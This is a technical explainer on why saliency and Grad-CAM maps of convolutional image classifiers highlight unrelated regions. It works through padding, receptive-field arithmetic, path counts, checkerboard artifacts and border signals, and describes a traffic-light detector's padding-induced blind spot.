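# Why unrelated image regions receive attribution in convolutional networks: padding, borders and receptive fields

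## Convolutions, padding and explanation maps: the background

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing small learned filters over it in successive layers to produce a score for each class. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, explanation map or heatmap, shows how much each region of the image contributed to one of those scores. Researchers overlay the map on the image and read it as showing where the network found its evidence. The highlighted area usually covers the object, but it often also covers something with no obvious connection to the object, such as a stretch of sky, a lawn, or a strip along the edge of the image.

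In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one network's explanation map for the class "English Springer" covers parts of a dog and also the woman holding it. In a fishing photograph for the class "tench", a freshwater fish, the highlights include trees and grass. The study's interpretation is that the network has come to rely on people and greenery because people often appear in photographs of pets and greenery often appears behind anglers. That may well be right, but maps like these can also arise in other ways, some of which have little to do with what the network learned. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what a convolutional layer computes, what it does at the border of the image, and how a score is turned back into a map.

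### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as grids of numbers, one per channel. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A kernel is a small grid of learned weights, often 3 × 3. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe convolution as sliding the kernel across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, and each position in it is a feature-map cell.

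The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through a tiny case with a 3 × 3 input and a 2 × 2 kernel:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix} * \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&25\\37&43\end{pmatrix}
$$

The top left cell is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three cells use the same four weights, shifted one step right, one step down, and one step both right and down.

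Real layers add a few things to this. If the input has several channels, the kernel has a separate slice of weights for each, and the layer adds the results together. It then adds a learned constant, the bias. For an input $X$ with channels $c$, a kernel $K$ and a bias $b$, the cell at position $(u,v)$ holds

$$
Z(u,v)=\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}K(c,i,j)\,X(c,u+i,v+j)+b .
$$

A layer has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Layers usually have a ReLU (rectified linear unit) between them, which replaces every negative number with zero. Adding a bias of −20 to the four sums above gives −1, 5, 17 and 23, which the ReLU changes to 0, 5, 17 and 23.

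Networks also shrink their feature maps, either with a larger stride or with pooling. The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step, and a stride of 2 produces about half as many cells in each direction. Pooling replaces each small block of cells with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so a 2 × 2 max pool would reduce the example to 23, while average pooling takes the mean.

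The kernel applies the same weights at every position, so a dog's ear should produce the same response wherever it appears in the image, except near the border.

### Padding

Without padding, a kernel larger than one pixel cannot be centred on the outermost pixels, so each layer's feature map is smaller than its input. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, which removes about 30% of the image, all from the margins.

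The standard remedy is zero padding, in which the layer surrounds its input with a border of zeros before applying the kernel. Convolutional layers often do this by default (Garcia Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023, *Padding Aware Neurons*). Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, give two reasons for it. Padding keeps feature maps at a constant size, which makes very deep networks practical and lets a network join maps from different layers. It also reduces a bias against pixels at the boundary, which fewer kernel positions cover.

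The padding options are called VALID (no padding), SAME (enough zeros to keep the size) and FULL (enough zeros for every possible overlap between kernel and input). The results for a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time over a 5 × 5 input are as follows.

| Option | Zeros added on each side | Output size | Kernel positions that cover a corner pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 0 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
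| SAME | 1 | 5 × 5 | 4 |
| FULL | 2 | 7 × 7 | 9 |

Nine kernel positions cover the central pixel under all three padding options. Only FULL padding covers a corner pixel as many times, but it makes the feature maps grow at every layer, so most networks use SAME.

For an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

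$$
o=\left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1 .
$$

The brackets round down, which can leave some of the padding unused. For example, a row of six pixels might have one zero at each end, with a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2. The kernel fits in three places and stops before it reaches the zero on the right, so the layer uses only the padding on the left. This is called uneven padding. A row of five pixels also gives three cells, but there the kernel uses both zeros.

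Zero padding can change activations near the border of a feature map. If every value in the input is 1 and the kernel is a 3×3 grid of ones, an interior cell comes out at 9. An edge cell comes out at 6, because three of its nine inputs are padding, and a corner cell comes out at 4. The feature map therefore has lower values along its border even though the input is uniform. A change in activation near the edge that comes from padding rather than image content is a border signal. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) report in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that padding can also occasionally produce high activations along the border, when zero is an unusual value for the layer's input. Their attribution method multiplies activations by gradients, so it could then highlight the border instead of the relevant features. To prevent this, they set the gradient to zero along the border before each backward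 step through a padded convolution.

### The receptive field of a cell

A cell in the first layer depends on a patch of the image the size of the kernel. A cell in the second layer depends on a patch of first-layer cells, so it draws on a larger area of the image. The theoretical receptive field of a cell is the set of all input pixels that can affect it. It grows with depth, and strides and pooling make it grow faster. Neighbouring cells' receptive fields overlap heavily, since moving one cell to the side shifts the field by only a few pixels. The effective receptive field, the part that affects the cell appreciably, is often much smaller than the theoretical one.

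### Two ways to finish a network

After the last convolutional layer, the network has a stack of feature maps and needs a single score per class. The part that does this is the head, and two designs are common. Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, contrasts them through two standard networks: ResNet-50 ends in one fully connected layer, VGG-16 in several. (A fully connected or dense layer gives every output its own weight for every input.)

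In a ResNet, global average pooling comes first. It reduces each feature map to its mean, and a linear layer then weights the means. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, the score, leaving out any bias, is

$$
S^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.
$$

Each map has one weight per class, which is the same at every position. If a map held the values 0, 5, 17 and 23 from the earlier example, it would pass on their mean, 11.25, and rearranging the values would not change the mean or the score.

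The VGG design flattens the feature maps into one long list, which it feeds to dense layers. Every cell of every map has its own weights, so a strong response at the top of the image can affect the output greatly while the same response at the bottom has no effect. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) use a modified VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer produces 256 maps of 14 × 14 cells, or 50,176 numbers. Connecting each number to all 4,096 units of the first dense layer takes about 205 million weights. Global average pooling would have reduced the maps to 256 numbers.

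Most classifiers convert class scores into probabilities in a final step called softmax. Attribution methods usually work with the score before that step.

### Maps computed from the gradient

The plainest attribution map takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every input pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

$$
E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x},
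$$

where $x$ is the image. A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would change the score a lot. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, glosses such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". The gloss is handy but goes further than the formula. A derivative measures sensitivity around the image as it stands. It does not measure how much of the score the pixel supplied.

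A common variant multiplies the derivative by the pixel value:

$$
E_{\text{input}\times\text{grad}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x},
$$

with $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel. A two-pixel "network" is enough to bring out the difference. Let the score be $3x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=10$. The gradient is (3, 1), which makes the first pixel the more important. Input times gradient is (0, 10), which gives the first pixel nothing at all. A pixel with the value zero always gets a zero under this method, however much the score would move if it changed.

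Integrated gradients, a third method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline image to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. It is meant to help with saturation, where a feature has already raised the score about as far as it can, so the local gradient is close to zero.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and the speckle spreads well into the background. Kim and colleagues tested whether such highlights can fall on a region that is useless for classification. They overwrote the upper left 10 × 10 pixels of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, with random noise, and trained a network on the result. Test accuracy did not change significantly. Although the noise held no information about the class, the gradient there was consistently non-zero across the test images. Kim and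 colleagues call maps like this untruthful. The word is debatable, since the derivative may be correct and the score would change if someone altered the patch. But the experiment shows that a non-zero gradient in a region does not imply that the region contains evidence for the class.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of the feature maps of a late layer, enlarged to image size. The original version needs a network with global average pooling and a linear layer, and it takes the weights $w^c_k$ from that linear layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extende​d the method to networks with other heads by computing the weights from gradients.

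First, take the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. Then average the derivatives over each map, which leaves one weight per map:

$$
\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .
$$

Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative totals to zero:

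$$
L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\right).
$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture.

Suppose two feature maps have 2 × 2 cells each. The first holds 0, 5, 17 and 23 and has the weight 0.2. The second holds 10, 0, 0 and 40 and has the weight −0.1. The weighted sums are −1, 1, 3.4 and 0.6, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The third cell, at the bottom left, is the brightest, although the fourth had the highest activation in both maps.

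The last step is to normalise the map, enlarge it and lay it over the image, which Cai (2025) describes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* as standard practice across this family of methods. For VGG the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell is displayed over a 16 × 16 pixel patch of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Interpolation smooths the boundaries between cells, so the viewer sees a soft blob instead of the coarse grid.

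Grad-CAM maps can look convincing. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show one map for "tiger cat" that covers only the cat and another for "boxer" that covers only the dog. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produces almost the same picture for both classes.

In a network with a global-average-pooling head, Grad-CAM loses no information when it averages the gradients over each feature map. The derivative of $S^c$ with respect to every cell of map $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$, so the mean equals each individual value, and Grad-CAM gives the original CAM up to a constant that normalising removes. If the network instead flattens the maps and passes them to dense layers, the derivatives differ from cell to cell, and averaging them into a single weight per map hides those differences.

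*FAME* (2026), which proposes a pixel-level alternative, points out that stretching the grid over the image assumes that only the pixels under a cell influence it. The receptive fields of deep networks are much larger than the area under a cell.

### Four origins of a highlight

When a map lights up a region that seems unrelated to the object, four different things may have happened.

An image region that seems unrelated to the object can receive attribution because the network's score really does depend on it. For example, a network might have learned to recognise a tench partly by the grass behind the angler. The border of the picture can also be useful to the network. Garcia Gasulla and colleagues describe filters that recognise where the border lies, and report finding them in most, if not all, convolutional models trained with a fixed padding scheme such as zeros. *Position, Padding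 and Predictions* (2021) compares networks with and without zero padding and finds the largest differences in accuracy close to the border, which fits the idea that padding supplies information about position.

*The map shows the evidence in the wrong place.* The network responds to a dog's ear, but the cell that carries the response sits over the sky beside the ear, so the enlarged map highlights the sky.

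Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a classifier whose head does not use the lower part of the feature maps, so a band along the bottom of the image has no influence on the score. Grad-CAM still gave positive attribution values inside that band.

The architecture of a convolutional network biases its explanation maps towards one region of the image, whatever the network has learned. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that these maps lean towards the middle of the image even when both the weights and the input are random. If the object is in a corner, the map may therefore highlight background in the middle.

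Suppose a photograph has a springer spaniel in one corner and grass in the middle, and the heatmap is brightest on the grass. This could happen for several reasons, and more than one may apply at once. The network may have learned that springers tend to appear with lawns. The bright cells may have responded to the dog, which lies within their receptive fields. The head may give those cells no weight, and Grad-CAM may have highlighted them because the same feature maps mattered elsewhere. The centre might also have been bright whatever the network's weights. The heatmap could look the same in every case. Kim and colleagues met this ambiguity when their own method's maps for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the flowers and grass around it. They wrote only that such things "may be helpful" to the network in identifying the butterfly.

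## What the arithmetic shows: how far a cell sees and how pixels are weighted

The size and position of a cell's theoretical receptive field depend only on the kernel widths, strides and padding, so anyone can work them out without running the network. Similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each pixel in the field affects the cell.

### The size and position of the receptive field

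It is enough to follow a single row of pixels, because the vertical direction works the same way. Three numbers describe the cells of a layer. The first, $r$, is the width of a cell's theoretical receptive field in image pixels. The second, $d$, is the distance in image pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields, and the third, $c$, is the centre of the first cell's field. For the image itself $r=1$, $d=1$ and $c=0$, counting pixels from 0. A layer with kernel width $k$, stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side changes the three numbers as follows:

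$$
r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,d_{l-1},\qquad
d_l=s_l\,d_{l-1},\qquad
c_l=c_{l-1}+\left(\frac{k_l-1}{2}-p_l\right)d_{l-1}.
$$

The kernel joins $k$ neighbouring cells whose centres are $d$ pixels apart, so the receptive field widens by $(k-1)d$ pixels. The stride multiplies this spacing. Padding moves the first kernel position $p$ cells to the left, and the middle of the kernel lies $(k-1)/2$ cells to the right of its left end.

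Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive equivalent rules by working backwards from the output. For a network of $L$ layers they arrive at

$$
r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .
$$

Padding does not appear in this formula. It affects where the fields lie but not how wide they are.

VGG-16 has thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions, each with a stride of 1 and one zero on each side. Between groups of convolutions it has 2 × 2 max pools with a stride of 2 and no padding. For a 224 × 224 image, the numbers develop like this up to the last convolution:

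| Layers | Cells per side | Field width $r$ | Spacing $d$ | First centre $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions | 224 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Max pool | 112 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two convolutions | 112 | 14 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Max pool | 56 | 16 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Three convolutions | 56 | 40 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Max pool | 28 | 44 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Three convolutions | 28 | 92 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Max pool | 14 | 100 | 16 | 7.5 |
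| Three convolutions | 14 | 196 | 16 | 7.5 |

The last three convolutions, which step across the image 16 pixels at a time, account for almost half of the final width. Araujo and colleagues list VGG-16 with a receptive field of 212 pixels and a spacing of 32 because they include the max pool that follows.

Each cell in the last convolutional layer can therefore draw on a field of 196 × 196 pixels, while its displayed patch, the square it fills in the enlarged map, is only 16 × 16, less than 1% of that area. The fields of horizontally adjacent cells share 180 of their 196 columns. A pixel in the middle of the image lies in the fields of 144 of the map's 196 cells, so a dog's eye there could in principle raise the value of a cell displayed over sky nearly 100 pixels away.

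The centre of cell $i$ lies at $7.5+16i$, and its field runs from pixel $16i-90$ to pixel $16i+105$. Since the image ends at pixel 223, only 2 of the 14 positions along each axis (6 and 7) have fields that fit inside it, which gives 4 cells out of 196. All the others have padding in their theoretical receptive fields. For a corner cell, only 106 of the field's 196 columns and 106 of its 196 rows lie within the image, so about 71% of the field's area lies outside. VGG-16 inserts new zeros at every convolution, so this outside area does not behave like a black frame around the photograph.

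In VGG-16 the displayed patch sits in the middle of the receptive field, but this is not true of every network. ResNets pad each convolution by $(k-1)/2$, which cancels the shift in $c$, and Araujo and colleagues note that the field centres then fall at 0, $d$, $2d$ and so on. ResNet-50 ends with 7 × 7 cells spaced 32 pixels apart, so along each axis the field centres lie at 0, 32 and so on up to 192. The displayed patches have their centres at 15.5, 47.5 and so on up to 207.5. The enlarged map therefore draws every cell about 16 pixels to the right of and below the centre of its field, because a 224-pixel image produces uneven padding in this network.

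ResNet-50's receptive fields are also wider than the image. Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for one implementation, and a common PyTorch version has 427. A theoretical receptive field that wide hardly narrows down where the evidence for a bright cell lies. It includes every pixel that could affect the cell, and some of those pixels may have almost no effect.

### Why the middle of the field counts most

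*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence on a cell by the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. The effective receptive field is the region where this derivative is not negligible.

Their derivation starts with a very simple network: $n$ convolutional layers with one channel, a stride of 1, no biases, no nonlinearities, and every weight equal to 1. To find the derivatives, put a 1 at the chosen cell and 0 at all the others, then go back through the layers. Each backward step convolves the row of numbers with the kernel. With a kernel of width 3, the first three steps give

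$$
\begin{array}{c}
1\quad 1\quad 1\\
1\quad 2\quad 3\quad 2\quad 1\\
1\quad 3\quad 6\quad 7\quad 6\quad 3\quad 1
\end{array}
$$

Each number is how many routes lead from a pixel to the cell. The outermost pixel has one route after three layers and still has one after 20, while the middle pixel goes from seven routes to about 377 million.

A route consists of $n$ steps, each of which goes one place left, one place right or straight on. If each option is equally likely, the share of routes that start at a given pixel equals the probability that $n$ random steps add up to its distance from the centre. The central limit theorem says that such sums approach a Gaussian, or bell curve, as $n$ grows. Luo and colleagues extend this to kernels with unequal weights. If the weights $w(m)$ are positive and add up to 1, they act as the probabilities of the different steps, and the variance after $n$ layers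 is

$$
\sigma^2=n\left(\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}m^2w(m)-\Big(\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}m\,w(m)\Big)^2\right).
$$

For equal weights this reduces to

$$
\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .
$$

Twenty layers with 3 × 3 kernels have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide. The standard deviation of the weights along each axis is $\sqrt{20\times 8/12}$, or about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the weight along that axis falls within the middle 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical width grows to 161 pixels, while the standard deviation only doubles, to 7.3. The effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field as layers are added, because its width grows with the square root of depth while the theoretical width grows linearly.

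The same reasoning gives a rough figure for VGG-16 if we assume that all its kernels have equal weights and that its pooling layers take averages instead of maxima. The layers' variances, each multiplied by the square of the spacing at that depth, add up to about 700, which gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels. That is far less than the theoretical width of 196 pixels, but large compared with a 16-pixel patch. Only about 5% of the weight would fall on the displayed patch.

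Luo and colleagues assume for this result that every layer has the same weights. The overall distribution converges to a bell curve, but the value at a single pixel can depart from it. Their proof does not cover kernels with negative weights, though its implications held reasonably well for such kernels in their experiments.

### Random weights, nonlinearities and training

Real networks start with random weights, about half of them negative. The expected derivative at every pixel is then zero, so Luo and colleagues calculate the derivative's variance. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $C$, each backward step convolves the map of variances with a kernel of ones and multiplies it by $C$. This is the same calculation as for equal weights, apart from a constant factor. In a random linear network, derivatives near the centre of the field therefore tend to be larger in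 magnitude, though their signs vary.

A ReLU blocks some of the routes. If the blocking is independent of the weights and of the gradients from later layers, it only introduces another constant factor. In experiments with 3 × 3 kernels, the linear networks produced Gaussian shapes and the networks with ReLUs produced nearly Gaussian ones. The pattern for a single image can look quite different, because a ReLU that outputs zero at the chosen cell removes the whole gradient. Luo and colleagues had to average over many runs to get a smooth shape. On logarithmic scales, the width of the effective field grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. The ratio of this width to the theoretical width had a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

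Strides enlarge the receptive field considerably, as do dilated kernels, which leave gaps between the cells they combine. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more convolutions, make it smaller because a route that bypasses a convolution does not spread sideways there.

Training can also enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 17 residual blocks and no downsampling to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its theoretical field was 74 × 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the 32 × 32 images. Its effective field grew markedly during training but still did not fill the image. A second ResNet, trained to label every pixel in street scenes, had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150 during training.

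Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, that the square-root rule does not carry over to commonly used ResNets. They measured the field of the central cell in the last 7 × 7 feature map of networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged the cell over all channels, computed its gradient for each picture in a set of bird photographs, discarded negative values and averaged the rest. They then fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the result.

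| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Fitted standard deviation, horizontal | Fitted standard deviation, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 | 60.6 | 58.7 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical width more than triples, while the fitted field stays about the same size or shrinks slightly. The three networks gave similar results after further training on a different set of images. Skip connections may partly explain why the fitted field doesn't grow, since the gradient can pass through short paths in even the deepest network. The fits are also limited by the image width, because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 pixels extends past the edges of a 224-pixel image. Even so, the square-root rule does not predict the size of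 the field in a trained ResNet well.

These measured fields are still much larger than the displayed patches. In ResNet-50, a patch is 32 pixels wide and contains only about 4% of the fitted Gaussian's weight. This percentage describes an average over channels and images. For one photograph and one class, the evidence behind a bright cell may be concentrated in a small part of the field, not necessarily the middle.

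Training can bring a network's filters closer to the model of equal positive weights. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, examined the filters of VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16. Training on CIFAR-10 made the filters in layers 2 to 6 vary more smoothly across their 3 × 3 grids, and training on ImageNet did the same in every layer except the first. Smoother filters are closer to a kernel of ones, though they can still have negative weights.

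Tomasini and colleagues trained networks on a toy task, judging whether two active pixels on an empty background were farther apart than a threshold. The filters became almost uniform, and for such filters they also prove that the field grows with the square root of depth, by treating each layer as one step of a random walk. The proof requires a deep network and an image much wider than the distance the walk typically covers, so that the walk rarely reaches the border. That condition fails for walks that start from cells near the edge of the map.

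Researchers also use measured receptive fields to check what a network has learned. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict how the internal structure of metals changes. The physical equations depend only on conditions close to each point, and the measured fields confirmed that the network's predictions had become similarly local.

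### Counting routes to the whole output

An effective receptive field describes one cell, but a class score draws on all of them. To see how pixels compare then, take a row of five pixels, add one zero at each end and apply a kernel of three ones. Each end pixel contributes to two output cells and each of the others to three, so the path counts are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. Adding layers of the same kind gives:

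| Layers | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Each new entry is the sum of the entry above it and that entry's neighbours. For example, the second pixel has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 routes after two layers. The end entries have only one neighbour to add, because a route that enters the padding stops there, where the value is zero whatever the pixels contain. The end pixels have 67% as many routes as the middle one after one layer, 56% after two and 52% after three. In a square image the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so after three layers a corner of a 5 × 5 image has 13 × 13 = 169 routes and the centre has 25 × 25 = 625.

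These counts are also gradients. Let $Y$ be the sum of all the cells in the last layer. By the chain rule,

$$
\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{\text{routes from }i}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} w ,
$$

where $w$ is the kernel weight at each step of the route. If every weight is 1, each product is 1 and the sum is the number of routes. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues produce maps of path counts in this way: they set all the weights to 1, add up the final convolutional layer and compute the gradient. The sum resembles what a real classifier computes, because global average pooling also gives every cell of a feature map the same weight.

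The path counts are the sum of the Gaussian fields of single cells, each a bell curve around its cell's centre. In the interior of a large image, the curves overlap evenly and their sum is constant. Near the border the sum falls, because there are no cells beyond the edge to contribute and because the padding cuts off some paths.

Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, give a formula for the width of the border zone where pixels have fewer routes than the maximum. For layers without dilation it is

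$$
E=\sum_{l=1}^{n}(k_l-p_l-s_l)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .
$$

In VGG-16, pixels near the border have fewer routes to the last convolution than pixels at the centre. Each padded convolution widens this border zone by the current spacing, in input pixels, between neighbouring positions in the feature map, and pooling adds nothing. By the last convolution the zone is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 90 pixels wide on each side, so in a 224 × 224 image only the central 44 × 44 pixels have the full count of about 2.5 trillion routes each. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues calculate a zone of 180 pixels for ResNet-50, so no pixel in a 224 × 224 image has the full count.

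Most of the loss of routes occurs close to the border, and a pixel 80 pixels from the edge loses very few, so the effect is weaker than the width of the zone suggests. Without padding, the loss is far more severe, and a corner pixel has a single route no matter how deep the network is. Some other padding methods give every pixel the same number of routes. An interactive page by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, lets readers compare the methods for one layer.

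Uneven padding makes the route counts asymmetric. In ResNet-50, none of the downsampling layers use the right and bottom padding when the image is 256 × 256. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues show that pixels on those two sides therefore have fewer routes, and that the peak moves towards the top left. A 257 × 257 image gives a symmetrical map.

Path counts depend only on the architecture, but gradients also depend on the learned weights, which can reverse the pattern. If we replace the kernel of ones with (1, −2, 1), which responds to thin lines, and apply it once to the five-pixel row, the derivatives of the summed output become −1, 0, 0, 0, −1. Only the end pixels, which have the fewest paths, now have non-zero gradients. For the three inner pixels, the positive and negative weights cancel. For each end pixel, one of the positive weights has no output cell to contribute to, so the remaining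 weights sum to −1.

The variance argument for a single cell also applies to the sum. In a linear network with independent random weights, the expected squared gradient at a pixel is proportional to its path count. Random weights therefore preserve the pattern on average, which gives some reason to expect a centre bias in gradient maps before any training, although a single draw of the weights can deviate from it.

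### Where checkerboards come from

Strides can produce differences between neighbouring pixels as well as between the centre and the border. Suppose a kernel of width 3 moves two pixels at a time, with one zero on the left. It covers the padding and pixels 0 and 1, then pixels 1 to 3, then pixels 3 to 5. The odd-numbered pixels fall under two kernel positions and the even-numbered ones under one, so the counts alternate 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions they multiply to give a repeating block:

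$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}
$$

One pixel in four has four times as many routes as its diagonal neighbours. A second layer of the same kind changes the route counts along a row to a repeating 1, 3, 2, 3, and the largest ratio in two dimensions rises to nine.

A kernel wider than the stride produces a checkerboard pattern whenever the stride does not divide its width. With a stride of 2, a kernel of width 2 covers every pixel once and a kernel of width 4 covers every pixel twice, so neither produces a checkerboard. A kernel of width 1 skips every other pixel. VGG networks show no checkerboard because their pools are 2 × 2 with a stride of 2. When Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the pooling kernels in VGG-19 to 3 × 3, a checkerboard appeared in the path counts. ResNets have several odd-sized kernels with a stride of 2, starting with the 7 × 7 convolution in the first layer.

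The checkerboard pattern remains after training. Kim, Choi and colleagues found it in a trained ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, both in the receptive fields of individual cells and in the output gradient averaged over many images. To test the explanation, they added a row and a column of zero weights to the odd-sized kernels in strided layers, making their sizes even. This left the network's output unchanged at first, but allowed further training to adjust the new weights. After that training, the measured fields no longer showed the checkerboard.

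In a gradient map of an ordinary ResNet, two adjacent pixels of the same clear sky can get quite different values because of where they fall on the kernel's grid. Kim, Choi and colleagues conclude that such maps can indicate which pixels contribute to the output but are unsuitable for judging a pixel's intrinsic importance. Grad-CAM does not pick up this pixel-level pattern from its gradients because it computes them only back to a late layer.

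## Inspecting trained networks: signals that padding leaves in feature maps

A blank image contains no object, edge or texture, so any pattern in its feature maps must come from the network. Researchers have fed blank images, noise and photographs to trained networks to see what padding does inside them. The signals padding leaves can extend far from the border, and some change the network's output.

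### How a border signal arises

Suppose the input is a row of eight black pixels, each with the value 0. The first layer copies each pixel and adds a bias of 1, which gives a row of eight ones. The second layer has no bias, and its kernel has the weights −1, 1 and 1, from left to right. Each interior cell of its output is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. At the left end, the −1 multiplies a padding zero, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2. At the right end, the last 1 multiplies a padding zero, so the output is −1 + 1 = 0.

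If every later layer uses the same kernel followed by a ReLU, the rows develop like this:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an endless row, every cell would hold 1 in every layer. Here the disturbance moves inwards by one cell per layer from each end, and by the fifth layer no cell holds 1. The two ends differ because the kernel is asymmetric.

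More generally, if a layer's input has the constant value $a$, an edge cell differs from an interior cell by

$$
Z_{\text{edge}}-Z_{\text{interior}}=-a\sum_{i\in P}w_i ,
$$

where $P$ is the set of kernel positions that lie on the padding. The signal vanishes if $a$ is zero, which is why the bias matters. Without it, the black row would stay at zero in every layer and match the padding exactly.

An experiment on networks that predict how objects will move fits this account. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) replaced the images with inputs that carried no visual information and tested whether the networks could still locate objects. With constant inputs, the networks succeeded only if they used zero padding. When the researchers removed the biases, zero padding no longer helped with all-zero inputs.

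### A detector with a blind spot

Alsallakh and colleagues began studying padding because of a puzzling failure in a traffic-light detector. In one frame of a driving sequence, it detected a small but visible light with a high score. In the next frame, the car's forward movement had shifted the light slightly in the picture, and the detector missed it completely.

To look for a cause, they fed the detector an all-zero image and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average was constant. The second layer's was constant except for a ring one cell wide, with lower values on the left side and higher values on the other three. In later layers the ring thickened into several lines, and from about the eighth layer these lines spread inwards. The same lines appeared in the feature maps of real road scenes, where they matched nothing in the picture.

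The detector looks for small objects at 45 × 80 positions, using the 512 feature maps of its eleventh convolutional layer. For the blank image, it correctly labelled every position as background. But in a horizontal band near the top, the background scores were higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light scores were much lower. In a real scene, a clearly visible traffic light in this band scored only 7%, far below the detector's cut-off. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the image up or down to move the light out of the band, its score became high. They also placed a single light at many positions in otherwise plain images, and the detector missed it exactly where the band was.

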